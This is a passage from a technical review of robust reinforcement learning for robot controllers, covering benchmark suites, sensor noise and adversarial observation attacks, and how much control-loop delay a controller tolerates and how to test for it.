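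The last family trains on futures that a learned model of the machine generates. All three of its methods build on an offline algorithm called IQL, and they gain only 2.5 points over it, with an interval that includes zero. The family ranks first of the five in the right-hand column because that column also counts the 7.3 points that come from IQL itself. The column of gains over the base better shows what a robust method adds, and the online methods do best there. The 5.5 points it lists for changed learning rules are probably too high, because two of the three methods are versions of ATLA, which has a larger training budget.

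The 10.3 and 5.1 point figures come from comparing whole groups of algorithms, so they too reflect both the effect of robust training and the strength of the base algorithms. They do not measure what someone would gain by adding robust training to an algorithm already in use.

In the Robust-Gymnasium experiments, the physics changes while the policy is still learning. Gu and colleagues tested OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, on Ant with varying wind and with gravity that oscillated between normal and twice normal. They also tested it on Hopper with varying torso and foot lengths. OMPO's return was significantly lower in both tasks than in undisturbed training. However, gravity in the Ant task averages one and a half times its normal value, so some of the loss there may come from the robot's greater weight and not from the variation itself.

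### Disturbed sensors, commands and timing

Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of disturbance separately on Hopper, with five settings each for observations, commands, dynamics and delay. The settings include observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, a constant offset on every motor, a 60-newton push and a one-step command delay.

Between them, two online methods led all four categories. Domain-randomized SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed commands. ATLA-SA, which trains PPO against falsified observations and gives the policy a memory, did best under disturbed observations and disturbed commands. Each led in the category it was designed for and in one it was not, since the SAC policy never trained with a delay and the opponent in ATLA-SA never altered the commands. RARL, which also targets changed dynamics, led in none. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's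 declared target does not reliably predict where it is strongest. A method designed for changes in friction and mass is therefore still worth considering for a robot that suffers from delay.

The result for observations is somewhat uncertain because the benchmark's attack on observations requires a feed-forward network (one without memory), and ATLA-SA uses a recurrent one. If ATLA-SA faced a weaker attack or none, its score is not comparable with the others.

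The two policies that fell below half of their nominal score under combined disturbances were trained with ATLA-SA, the strongest online method in the library, and RORL, the strongest offline one, which trains a policy to react similarly to similar observations. Chen and colleagues adapted the disturbance ranges from two earlier robotics papers. On Hopper, the combined disturbances were changed friction, mass and motor strength, pushes of 119 newtons, noisy torques and commands that arrived one or two steps late. Delay alone lowered the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that acts late falls over. On Pusher, the object-pushing task, moving the goal by 0.25 metres lowered the score by about a quarter. Of the single kinds of disturbance, changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks.

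Even a short delay reduced performance on Hopper. The delay was one or two steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds, which is about the same as the Minitaur's delay or shorter, and far less than the Mini Pupper's. Neither ATLA-SA nor RORL includes delay in training, so the result shows how much performance can drop when training leaves it out. A policy trained with delayed commands might lose much less. The Pusher result is harder to apply to a real machine because its joint damping varies from a fiftieth to 1,800 times the nominal value, much more than anyone would expect of one robot arm.

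In Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the commands of HalfCheetah. The return of PPO dropped quickly as the noise increased, and it dropped more when the noise was present only in testing than when it was also present in training. In similar tests where two cooperating policies split control of HalfCheetah's joints, noise reduced performance less when it affected only some of the policies' signals.

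The suite also includes an attacker that uses a large language model, which receives the robot's state and its latest rewards and returns a falsified state. On Ant, this reduced the return of PPO more than random noise drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8. Attacking every 100 steps did more harm than attacking every 500 steps. The comparison with random noise may not be fair. In the code example that Gu and colleagues give, the prompt includes an instruction to keep changes within the permitted range, but the program passes on the model's reply without checking it. If the model sometimes exceeded that range, the attacker would look stronger than it is. The random noise is also always positive, so it acts partly as a constant offset.

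### Humanoids, a drawer and muscles

Most of the tasks so far use small simulated machines and measure only how well the machines move. Chen and colleagues also tested two larger robots in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. They compared five versions of PPO: plain, domain-randomized, ATLA and two "robust safe" methods, RAMU and SPiDR, which are also designed to keep a safety cost below a limit. These tests used three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

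The first robot is the Unitree G1, a humanoid. Its performance score is the return under five conditions outside the training ranges, such as a foot friction of 0.1 when training used 0.2 to 1.1. Its safety score is the share of episodes in which the robot stays up for 20 seconds with its commands delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. With the two highest-performing policies, the robot stayed up in only about a quarter of the delayed episodes, while SPiDR kept both scores high.

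The other robot is a Franka arm that has to open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres. SPiDR and the domain-randomized policy did equally well at this task, with a performance of 99.6 percent over fourteen conditions outside the training ranges. However, SPiDR kept strain against the joint limits within the allowed amount in 84 percent of episodes, while the domain-randomized policy never did.

These results are good evidence for measuring safety separately, but weaker evidence for SPiDR's method. Training placed no constraint on the domain-randomized policy's joint-limit cost, so it did not discourage straining the joints. The five policies also trained under different conditions. Plain PPO and RAMU trained only on the nominal task, and the settings for the domain-randomized policy list delay for the drawer but not for the humanoid. Some of SPiDR's advantage in surviving delay may therefore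 come from its training conditions.

Gu and colleagues compared two other safe methods on a two-legged walker, adding noise of standard deviation 0.15 or 0.3 to either the commands or the observed safety cost. CRPO degraded quickly, while PCRPO did better with noise than without. Noise in the observations reduced both methods' reward.

Chen and colleagues' last test used π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. They fine-tuned it on recorded demonstrations of two robot arms fitting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight factors in simulation. The policy kept 95 percent of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 percent under the strongest blur. The size of the image change does not explain the drop under blur, because the strongest blur changed the image by only 13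 percent, while a change in brightness altered it about seven times as much and barely reduced performance.

This policy learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so it offers no evidence about robust reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also scored it indirectly, by how closely the arms followed the joint positions in the recorded demonstration rather than by how many batteries they inserted. The test does show that the same disturbance software works on a very different kind of controller, and that anyone who tests a camera-based policy should include blur.

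MSK-Bench uses muscle-driven bodies that many standard algorithms fail to control even before any test disturbance is added. Six of its 22 tasks test balance, such as standing on one leg, six test locomotion, and ten involve terrain or objects, such as stairs and doors. Ou and colleagues trained four algorithms on all 22 tasks. DynSyn-SAC, which adds structure to SAC's muscle commands, succeeded in 57 percent of balance episodes and 81 percent of locomotion episodes. Plain SAC succeeded in 42 percent of balance episodes and 0 percent of locomotion episodes, and PPO succeeded in none of the balance episodes.

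These success rates affect the suite's robustness score, which is the area under the success curve. A policy that never succeeds without added noise has almost no area under its curve, so the score largely reflects whether a policy can do the task at all. For example, a controller that imitates recorded human motion failed on the stairs even with no change to the muscles' strength. The separate success curves are a better measure of how much a disturbance lowers performance, but only for policies that can do the task without it.

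### How far the rankings carry over

The base algorithm affects both the size of the gains and how well the controller learns each task. In RobustRLlib, algorithms that reuse old data, such as SAC, generally did better on the walking and running robots. Algorithms that learn only from fresh data, such as PPO, did better in one of the mazes and in car racing. SAC's advantage does not extend to every walking body, since it failed at muscle-driven locomotion. A robust method that does best on Hopper may therefore be a poor choice for another machine if its base algorithm learns badly there. It is sensible to first find an algorithm that masters the nominal task and then compare robust versions of it.

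All four newer suites run in simulation, and nobody has shown that their rankings predict which policy does best on a physical robot. Chen and colleagues come closest with the battery task, where they took the sizes of two disturbances from hardware logs, but most changes in their main grid are simply round numbers. Some real machines will never differ from their model by 40 percent, but a delivery robot carrying a load as heavy as itself will differ by more.

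The suites are also less independent than their number suggests. Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi co-wrote both Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib, and several methods that do well in these suites come from members of the same teams, including PCRPO, which Gu co-wrote, and SPiDR and RSC, which Shi co-wrote. RSC did better than ATLA and another method in two Robust-Gymnasium tasks, but those tasks change related features of the scene together, such as the distance to a door and the height of its handle, and RSC was built for such changes. Researchers naturally include methods they know well, and RSC did not lead in any of the four Hopper categories in RobustRLlib, but a comparison by an unconnected group would still carry more weight. Few may exist so far, since Schott and colleagues describe RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption.

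The software is the most useful part of these suites for someone testing controllers for a particular machine. RRLS accepts new parameter ranges, and RobustRLlib accepts new disturbances and tasks. A tester can use the published rankings to pick the two or three most promising methods, then rerun them on a simulator of the machine, replacing the published parameter ranges and disturbance sizes with values measured on the machine itself.

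## Testing with noisy, faulty and attacked sensors

Sensor errors are the easiest disturbance to add in simulation, because software can alter a reading before it reaches the policy without changing the simulated physics. The four common forms of ordinary error are noise, bias, dropouts, in which no reading arrives for one or more steps, and quantization, which rounds each reading to the nearest value the sensor can report. A tester should try each separately, because they harm a controller in different ways and need different repairs.

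### How a sensor error becomes a wrong command

In the toy model of a leaning robot, each command is −1.2 times the measured lean. Independent sensor noise with a standard deviation of σ makes the lean vary with a standard deviation of about 1.2σ. Replacing −1.2 with −0.5 reduces this to about 0.6σ, but the robot recovers more slowly. Two steps after a push that creates a lean of 1, the gentler rule leaves a lean of 0.25, compared with 0.04 for the stronger one. A controller that reacts strongly recovers faster but also passes more noise to the motors. Unlike the error from noise, the error from a constant bias does not shrink when the controller reacts more gently, and removing it takes calibration or a second sensor.

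The effect of a dropout depends on what replaces the missing reading, since the network needs a number for every input. Suppose the lean sensor fails just after the push, and the software repeats the last value, 1. The rule then subtracts 1.2 at every step, and the lean goes from 1 to −0.2, −1.4 and −2.6. If the software substitutes zero instead, the rule makes no correction and the lean stays at 1.

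Replacing a sensor reading with zero can give the network an extreme input. Training software usually normalizes each reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a robot's trunk height averages 0.30 metres with a standard deviation of 0.02, a raw zero becomes −15, far outside the range of the training data. A test report should therefore state the substitute value and whether the software inserts it before or after normalization.

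The length of the gaps in the sensor readings matters as well as their number. At 50 decisions per second, losing a tenth of the readings means losing five per second. If the losses are spread out, each repeated value is only 20 milliseconds older than it should be. If all five are consecutive, the policy has no new reading for 100 milliseconds.

Velocities computed from positions are especially vulnerable to noise. Suppose a position reading can be wrong by up to 1 millimetre, and software computes velocity from two readings taken 1 millisecond apart. If the first reading is 1 millimetre too low and the second is 1 millimetre too high, a stationary machine appears to move 2 millimetres in 1 millisecond, or 2 metres per second. Taking the readings 10 milliseconds apart cuts this false velocity to 0.2 metres per second, but the result is then an average over the last 10 milliseconds, so it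 lags the true velocity by about 5 milliseconds.

For a position error of up to e, a spacing of Δt and a steady acceleration of a, the largest velocity error is

2e/Δt + aΔt/2

The table uses e = 1 millimetre and a = 10 metres per second squared, with errors in metres per second.

| Spacing | From position errors | From lag | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 2.00 | 0.005 | 2.005 |
| 10 ms | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
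| 20 ms | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50 ms | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A spacing of 20 milliseconds gives the smallest error here. The best spacing for a running controller is probably shorter, because lag can also destabilize the feedback loop. A constant offset of 1 millimetre would cause no velocity error, since the subtraction removes it.

Quantization has a similar effect on speed. A joint encoder with 4,096 steps per turn has a resolution of 0.0015 radians, which is more than fine enough for measuring a leg's angle. But if software computes speed from readings 1 millisecond apart, the smallest nonzero speed it can report is 1.5 radians per second. A joint turning steadily at 0.5 radians per second then appears to stand still for about two readings out of three and to move three times too fast on the third. Because the motor-level controller's damping depends on joint speed, these jumps in measured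 speed cause jumps in motor torque, even if the policy does not use the speed reading.

### One test where noise did little harm, and one where it did

Some controllers tolerate a lot of noise. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, simulated a cylinder in a stream of fluid. Vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder, so the sideways force on it, called lift, rises and falls in a regular cycle. Rotating the cylinder back and forth at the right moments weakens the vortices. The controller sets the rotation with a formula:

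a = 0.2 cos(φ − 164°)

Here φ is the current phase of the cycle, which the controller estimates from the lift and its rate of change. Without noise, the controller reduced a combined measure of drag and lift by 3.83 percent.

Kong and Fresca then added noise to the lift signal with standard deviations of about 12, 29 and 59 percent of the signal's own. The reductions were 3.83, 3.76 and 3.63 percent. The strongest noise lowered the reduction by 0.20 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the gain. They tested eight starting conditions with only one random noise sequence for each condition and noise level, so they did not measure how much the result varies between sequences.

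Several features make this case favourable. The controller is a fitted formula with two coefficients that reads a single signal, rather than a trained network that combines dozens. A filter smooths the lift before the phase calculation, with a time constant of about a tenth of a cycle. Noise can shift the timing of the rotation but can never push the rotation beyond 0.2. Timing errors also have little effect, because with a phase error of δ, roughly cos δ of the command still acts as intended. An error of 18 degrees therefore loses only about 5 percent. Finally, the cylinder cannot fall over, so a few bad commands don't end the episode.

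The same paper also tests a less favourable case, a chaotic one-dimensional field with eight sensors and eight actuators. At one setting of the field, noise was about as large as the signal and raised the controller's cost by 109 percent. Kong and Fresca added a filter that predicts each reading from its previous estimate and the last action, and gives the new measurement a weight of one tenth. The filter reduced the cost from 135 to 75 without retraining the controller.

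The noise level was expressed relative to the signal measured while the controller was running, which is the right method for such a test. A controller that calms a system also shrinks the signal it reads, while the sensor noise stays the same. Noise that is small relative to the uncontrolled signal can therefore be large relative to the signal that remains when the controller is working well.

### The state-adversarial decision process

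Random errors have no aim. To find out how badly sensor errors of a given size could hurt, a tester has to let an opponent choose them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to the ordinary process: for each true state s, a set B(s) of false states that the attacker may report in its place. In their experiments, the set is

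B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i }

The attacker picks a false state ŝ from this set, and the policy chooses its action from π(a | ŝ). The machine then moves from its true state, with probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and the reward also depends on the true state. For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest attack satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r + γV(s′) | true state s, action from π(· | ŝ) ]

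This differs from the partially observable process because the attacker can choose a harmful error every time. In the partially observable process, observations follow fixed probabilities, which determine how often a harmful error occurs.

The budget ε applies to normalized readings, so its physical size differs between sensors. If normalization divides each reading by its standard deviation and ε = 0.075, an attacker can falsify a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians by up to 0.0225 radians, or 1.3 degrees. For a joint speed with a standard deviation of 4 radians per second, the limit is 0.3 radians per second. These errors are not extreme, as Weddington and colleagues measured position noise of 0.101 radians on their $300 robot, over four times the angle limit.

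A policy that ignores its readings is immune to such an attack, so it can outperform one that relies on them. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which the attacker swaps the states it reports and reduces the ordinary optimal policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one, but this no longer holds under attack. There may also be no single policy that is best from every state, because protecting one state can mean giving up value in another.

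### Why the best attack is a reinforcement-learning problem

To do the most damage, an attacker has to plan ahead, as a controller does, rather than choose the most harmful false reading at each step separately. A false reading that barely reduces the reward now may make the robot shift its weight onto the wrong leg, so that a small error causes a fall half a second later.

As Zhang and colleagues proved, an attacker who faces a fixed policy has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve:

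| Element | For the controller | For the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| State | The robot's situation | The same true situation |
| Action | A command to the motors | A false reading within B(s) |
| Reward | r | −r |
| Environment | The robot and its surroundings | The robot, its surroundings and the frozen policy |

The last row is the key step. Because the policy no longer changes, it maps each false reading to fixed probabilities of action, and the attacker can treat it as one more part of the machine. The chance of moving from s to s′ after reporting ŝ is

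P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

An optimal attack therefore exists under mild conditions, and an algorithm such as PPO can search for it. This holds when the policy responds only to its current reading. If the policy has a memory, the attacker's state must also include the contents of that memory.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, demonstrated the idea on a small grid with a target and several traps. The policy was a table of the best move for each square, with no neural network. The attacker could only replace the true square with a neighbouring one, but it still made the policy walk into a trap repeatedly. Policies without neural networks can therefore also be sensitive to false readings. A policy that is optimal with correct readings may pass close to danger because a safety margin has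 no benefit when the readings are correct.

### Attacks from weak to strong

**Random noise** is the baseline. The program draws each error at random within ±ε, without using the policy or the reward.

**One-step gradient attacks** use the network's slopes. A neural network is differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change in each reading would affect a chosen loss L, for example one that grows as the preferred action becomes less likely. The attack then moves every reading by the full budget in the harmful direction:

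ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s))

Zhang and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues used this method in 2017 against policies that play Atari video games. The method calculates the gradient only once, at the true reading, and that gradient may be misleading a short distance away. Later attacks take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient at each one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a ten-step attack reduced an ordinary policy's score in Pong from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest, while changing no pixel by more than 1/255 of its range.

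An attack can change a controller's command more than random noise of the same size, and the gap grows with the number of readings. Suppose a command depends equally on 100 readings, each with a slope of w. If the errors all have size ε but random signs, most of them cancel, and the command typically changes by about 10wε. An attacker who gives every error the harmful sign changes it by 100wε. Running the random test for longer is very unlikely to find this worst case, because the chance that 100 random signs all match the harmful ones is about 1 in 10³⁰.

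**Critic-based attacks** try to make the action bad and not merely different. Many learning algorithms train a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the return after taking action a in state s. The attack looks for the false reading that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimate:

minimize Q(s, π(ŝ)) over ŝ in B(s)

The true state s stays in the first position because the action takes effect there. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of the attack wrongly put the false state in that position too, and that the corrected version did more damage. The attack depends on the accuracy of the critic, which was learned to help train the policy and may be inaccurate for unusual actions. PPO doesn't learn such a critic, only V(s), the value of a state. Minimizing V(ŝ) finds a false state that would be bad if it were real, but not necessarily one that provokes a bad action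 in the true state.

**The maximal action difference attack**, or MAD, needs no critic. It looks for the false reading that changes the policy's action probabilities the most. For a policy that draws its commands from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, this amounts to

maximize (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)) over ŝ in B(s)

This measures how far the average command moves, in units of the policy's own randomness. The difference and its slope are both zero at the true reading, so the search needs some random noise to start. MAD is simple and takes little compute, but a large change in a command is not necessarily harmful. For example, a robot may swing a leg differently in mid-air and still land safely.

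Zhang and colleagues justify MAD by showing that the loss of value is at most a constant times the largest change in the action probabilities. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward for one step. For γ = 0.99, that is 19,802 times the largest reward, whereas the values of two policies can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the action probabilities change by less than about 1 percent. It supports the idea behind MAD but is of little use for estimating the damage.

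**Robust Sarsa** repairs the critic. The attacker first runs the finished policy and trains a new critic on what happens, using Sarsa, a standard method for estimating the value of a policy's actions. The loss has two parts:

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first part makes each estimate agree with the reward that followed plus the next estimate. The second penalizes a critic whose estimates change sharply when the action changes slightly, because the slopes of such a critic would send the attack in useless directions. The attacker then uses this new critic in the critic-based attack.

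**SA-RL**, the learned adversary, treats the attack as a reinforcement-learning problem. A second network receives the true state and outputs a shift for every reading, and the software limits each shift to the budget. The network learns by trial and error to minimize the policy's return. Because it optimizes over whole episodes, it can set up a fall several steps ahead. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on two simulated runners, Robust Sarsa made the robots stop, while the learned adversary made them run backwards. The same adversary can also help train a more robust policy.

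**PA-AD**, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, has two parts. The first uses reinforcement learning to choose which way to push the policy's action in each state. The second uses the policy's gradients to find a false reading that pushes the action that way. A robot usually has far fewer motors than sensor readings, so the first part searches a smaller space than SA-RL does.

### What the attacks do to ordinary policies

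Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran all of these except the one-step attack on PPO policies with no defence. For each task, they trained 17 policies, ran the attacks that need less computing on all of them, and chose a policy with median results. They then ran SA-RL and PA-AD, which need much more computing, on that policy only. The table gives the chosen policies' average returns on four simulated bodies.

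| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Undisturbed | 3081 | 4662 | 5048 | 5381 |
| Random noise | 2923 | 4628 | 4463 | 5329 |
| Critic-based | 2035 | 4584 | 3281 | 4696 |
| MAD | 1763 | 4507 | 918 | 1768 |
| Robust Sarsa | 756 | 1062 | 1049 | 1097 |
| SA-RL | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1398 |
| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3107 |

Random noise does not test the worst case, and a good score under it is almost no evidence that a controller can withstand chosen errors of the same size. Random noise lowers Ant's return by 1 percent, while the PA-AD attack, with the same limit on every reading, lowers it from 5381 to −3107. Random noise lowers the return of Walker2d, a two-legged walker, by less than 1 percent, Hopper's by 5 percent and HalfCheetah's by 12 percent. The strongest attack leaves Walker2d with 7 percent of its undisturbed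 return and Hopper with 3 percent, and makes HalfCheetah's return negative.

Some attacks also make a policy look more robust than it is. On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa cuts the policy's return to less than a quarter, while the critic-based attack and MAD each leave more than 96 percent of it.

No single attack is strongest in every environment. SA-RL does the most damage on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD does the most on Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper, PA-AD is slightly weaker than Robust Sarsa. PA-AD's lead on Walker2d is uncertain, because returns under SA-RL there have a mean of 719 and a standard deviation of 1079. A tester should run several attacks and report the lowest return. That figure is only an upper estimate of the worst-case return, because a learned adversary can get stuck in training. It is worth training the adversary from several seeds and keeping the most damaging one.

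These results are for one selected policy per task, but an independent set of policies performed similarly. On a simulated humanoid, Li and colleagues measured a return of 5227 without disturbance, 5320 under random noise and 910 under the Robust Sarsa attack. Zhang and colleagues had earlier measured 5271, 5648 and 1036. In both cases the return was slightly higher with random noise than without it, probably by chance. Having few sensors does not protect a controller either. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a controller that balances a pole on a cart using only four readings, and its return fell from 1000 to 92 with an attack budget of 0.3.

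### How realistic the attacker is

Every attack stronger than random noise requires some access to the policy. The gradient, critic-based, MAD, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD attacks need the policy network's gradients, which in practice means a copy of its weights. An attacker might get one from a published policy or from the memory of a robot bought for the purpose. SA-RL needs no gradients, since Zhang and colleagues treat the policy as a black box that they can run, but it does need a very large number of practice episodes and the true state at every step. An attacker can get both by running a copy of the controller in a good simulator. Practising on the real machine would cause repeated falls that the owner would notice. An attack may also succeed without a copy, because attacks designed against one network often work on another that does the same task. Behzadan and Munir used this in 2017 against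 game-playing policies.

The less plausible assumption is that the attacker controls every sensor. The attacker in these tests changes every input independently and precisely at each step. On a real machine, this would require access to the software or wiring between the sensors and the policy, and an intruder with that access could often send false commands directly to the motors. Someone without access to the electronics may be able to disturb one sensor, for example by broadcasting a false GPS signal, but has much less control over the exact error.

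The standard tests also permit some false readings that are very unlikely to occur. For example, 15 of the 48 inputs to the Go1 quadruped's walking policy are its own previous outputs and the user's velocity request, which don't come from sensors, so a test that attacks all 48 would overstate the danger from the sensors. A robot that calculates joint speeds from joint positions cannot have arbitrary errors in both, because the errors in position determine the errors in speed. Readings that break this relation are also easier for monitoring software to detect.

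Full attacks are therefore a poor forecast of what most robots will encounter, and random noise alone is too lenient. The attack programs can also cover the ground in between if the tester restricts them to errors that the machine could really have:

- Set a separate limit for each sensor from its measured error, and a limit of zero for inputs that come from software.
- Falsify the raw measurements, and let the robot's own software compute speeds and other derived values from them.
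- To test for bias, search for the most harmful set of offsets and hold it for the whole episode.
- To test for a fault or a jammed sensor, let the attacker change one sensor at a time, with a much larger limit.

The search for harmful offsets is the most relevant of these to a machine that nobody is attacking. Twelve joint encoders that are each miscalibrated by up to a degree have 4,096 combinations of extreme errors, and a robot that leaves the factory with a bad combination keeps it until someone recalibrates the encoders. A test that adds new random noise at every step would not show the effect of these constant errors.

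## Testing for delay and compensating for it

A delayed reading can be accurate when the sensor takes it and wrong by the time the policy receives it. The error depends on how fast the machine is moving. If a robot's trunk tips at 2 radians per second and the reading is 76 milliseconds old, the measured angle is off by 0.15 radians, or nearly 9 degrees. The same delay causes no error while the robot stands still, so a test at rest will not reveal the delay.

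### Where the time goes

A control loop loses time in several places, and messages can also arrive irregularly or not at all.

| Problem | What happens | How to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation delay | A reading takes time to reach the policy | Store the readings and pass on the one from d steps ago |
| Action delay | A command takes time to reach the motors | Hold the commands in a queue of length d |
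| Computation time | The network takes time to produce a command | Add it to either of the delays above |
| Jitter | The delay varies between messages | Draw a new delay for every message |
| Packet loss | A message never arrives | Repeat the last reading or command |

*At Human Speed* (2018), an early study of delay in deep reinforcement learning, uses a queue to delay every command by exactly d steps. The simulator puts each new command at the back of the queue and executes the one at the front.

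*Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows that only the sum of observation delay, computation time and action delay affects the policy's decisions. If a sensor takes 30 milliseconds, the network 15 and the connection to the motors 5, the tester can simulate a single observation delay of 50 milliseconds. This assumes that all readings are equally old. If camera images arrive later than joint angles, each needs its own simulated delay. *QuadKAN* (2025) describes training a four-legged robot with a depth camera in this way.

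Computation time has a different effect if the machine can stop and wait for the network. *Homeward* (2026) tests robot arms with a computation delay of 0.25 seconds, or five control steps, and compares holding the arm still during the delay with letting it keep moving while the network works from images that are five steps old. Acting on old images lowered the frozen policies' scores by 15 to 48 points. These policies plan several commands at once, and a plan based on an old image repeats motion the arm has already made. Holding the arm still avoids this problem, but a walking robot cannot pause in mid-stride.

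### Why delay breaks the Markov property

In the toy model of a leaning robot, each command is added to the lean. If the latest reading is 1 but is one step old, and the robot has since carried out a command of −1.2, the lean is now −0.2. If that command was 0 instead, the lean is still 1. The right next commands have opposite signs in these two cases, but the policy receives the same reading.

With delay, the present state depends on the old reading and on every command since. A policy that receives only the reading lacks part of the state, so its inputs no longer satisfy the Markov property. In the simplest simulated task in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020), SAC did little better than chance with an action delay of a single step. It learned the task when its input also included the missing command.

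### How much delay a loop tolerates

A slightly more realistic model includes gravity, which makes a lean grow by itself. Let x be the lean, a the rate at which it grows, and u the correction. The controller multiplies a reading that is T seconds old by a gain k:

x′(t) = a x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k x(t − T)

Without delay, the lean shrinks whenever k exceeds a. Delay makes the correction arrive late, so the lean overshoots and swings back and forth. At the longest tolerable delay, the swings neither grow nor shrink. Substituting a steady swing with angular frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions:

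k cos(ωT) = a and k sin(ωT) = ω

Squaring and adding them gives ω = √(k² − a²), and the first condition then gives the limit:

T_max = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

The loop is stable only if k exceeds a and T is below T_max. The table uses a = 2 per second, so an uncorrected lean grows 2.7-fold every half second. Recovery time is how long the lean takes to shrink to 37 percent of its size when there is no delay.

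| Gain k | Recovery time without delay | Longest tolerable delay | Duration of one full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 5 s | 0.469 s | 6.9 s |
| 4 | 0.5 s | 0.302 s | 1.8 s |
| 10 | 0.125 s | 0.140 s | 0.64 s |

A controller with a higher gain k recovers faster but tolerates less delay. As k falls toward a, the longest tolerable delay rises toward 1/a, here 0.5 seconds, but never reaches it, so no gain can stabilize this robot with a delay of 0.5 seconds. This limit applies to controllers that use only the latest reading, but a controller that also uses its own past commands can tolerate longer delays.

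*LoComposition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two learned gaits for a four-legged robot. The more dynamic gait handled harder terrain in simulation and had all four feet off the ground 22 to 26 percent of the time. The calmer gait always kept at least one foot down. An extra 20-millisecond action delay, which was not part of either policy's training, raised the calmer gait's velocity error from 0.19 to 0.26 and the dynamic gait's from 0.17 to 0.47. The gaits differ in more than how strongly they react, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gain, but it does show that a gait that is slightly more accurate without delay can be much less accurate with it.

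### Running a delay sweep

The tester runs the policy with delays of 0, 1, 2 and more control steps, going well past the delay measured on the machine, and converts the steps to milliseconds because their length varies between tasks. In *At Human Speed*, five steps of an Atari game last 333 milliseconds. Ten steps last 80 milliseconds for the simulated Hopper but 500 for HalfCheetah.

Real delays rarely equal a whole number of steps. *QuadKAN* handles the remainder by mixing two stored readings. For a delay T and a spacing δ between readings, let n be the whole number of steps in T/δ and α the fraction left over. The policy then receives

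(1 − α) s(t − n) + α s(t − n − 1)

With readings every 20 milliseconds, a delay of 50 milliseconds gives n = 2 and α = 0.5, so the policy receives the average of the readings from two and three steps ago. Averaging reduces independent sensor noise by about 30 percent, so the tester should add the noise afterwards to keep it at its intended level.

Delay can also vary from one message to the next, which is called jitter. Ramstedt and colleagues recorded the delays between a computer and a flying robot over WiFi. Most were short, but a few reached a second. In their simulation, with steps of 20 milliseconds, newer messages almost always overtook any that took longer than 80 milliseconds. The receiver should discard overtaken messages, which requires a time stamp on each one. A simulator that draws a random delay for every reading but doesn't discard old ones will sometimes give the policy an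 older reading after a newer one, which would never happen on a well-designed robot.

With this rule, jitter and packet loss both change the age of the latest reading. If the usual delay is two steps and three readings in a row go missing, the age rises from 2 to 3, 4 and 5 steps and then drops back to 2. As with sensor dropouts, the tester should try both scattered losses and long gaps.

The sweep should record oscillation as well as falls. In the model with k = 4, each full swing is about 35 percent as large as the previous one at a delay of 0.25 seconds, and about 80 percent as large at 0.29 seconds. At 0.31 seconds, each swing is about 14 percent larger than the last, and the robot eventually falls. Counting only falls would give the first two delays the same score, although the second leaves almost no margin. Comparing successive peaks in the trunk's angle after a standard push reveals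 the difference. In this model, a full swing at the limit always lasts more than four times the delay, so a much faster vibration probably has another cause, such as noisy speed readings.

### How much performance is lost

Wang and colleagues trained and tested SAC with delays on four simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. With a fixed delay of one step, its average performance was 40 percent of what it achieved without delay. This fell to 21 percent with two steps, 5 percent with four and about zero with eight. When the delay varied up to a maximum, SAC did somewhat better, reaching 63 percent with a maximum of one step and 18 percent with a maximum of four, probably because the average delay was shorter.

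Lee, Kim and Han (2026) confirm these losses in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*. SAC trained on Hopper with a delay of five steps, or 40 milliseconds, had a return of 89, compared with 2,435 without delay. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the return was negative.

In both of these studies the delay was present throughout training, so the low scores show that SAC failed to learn, not how far a good policy's score would drop if a delay appeared later. The *LoComposition* test measures that drop for two gaits, and RobustRLlib's combined-disturbance test does so for Hopper. A test report should state whether the policy was trained with the delay.

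### Adding recent commands to the observation

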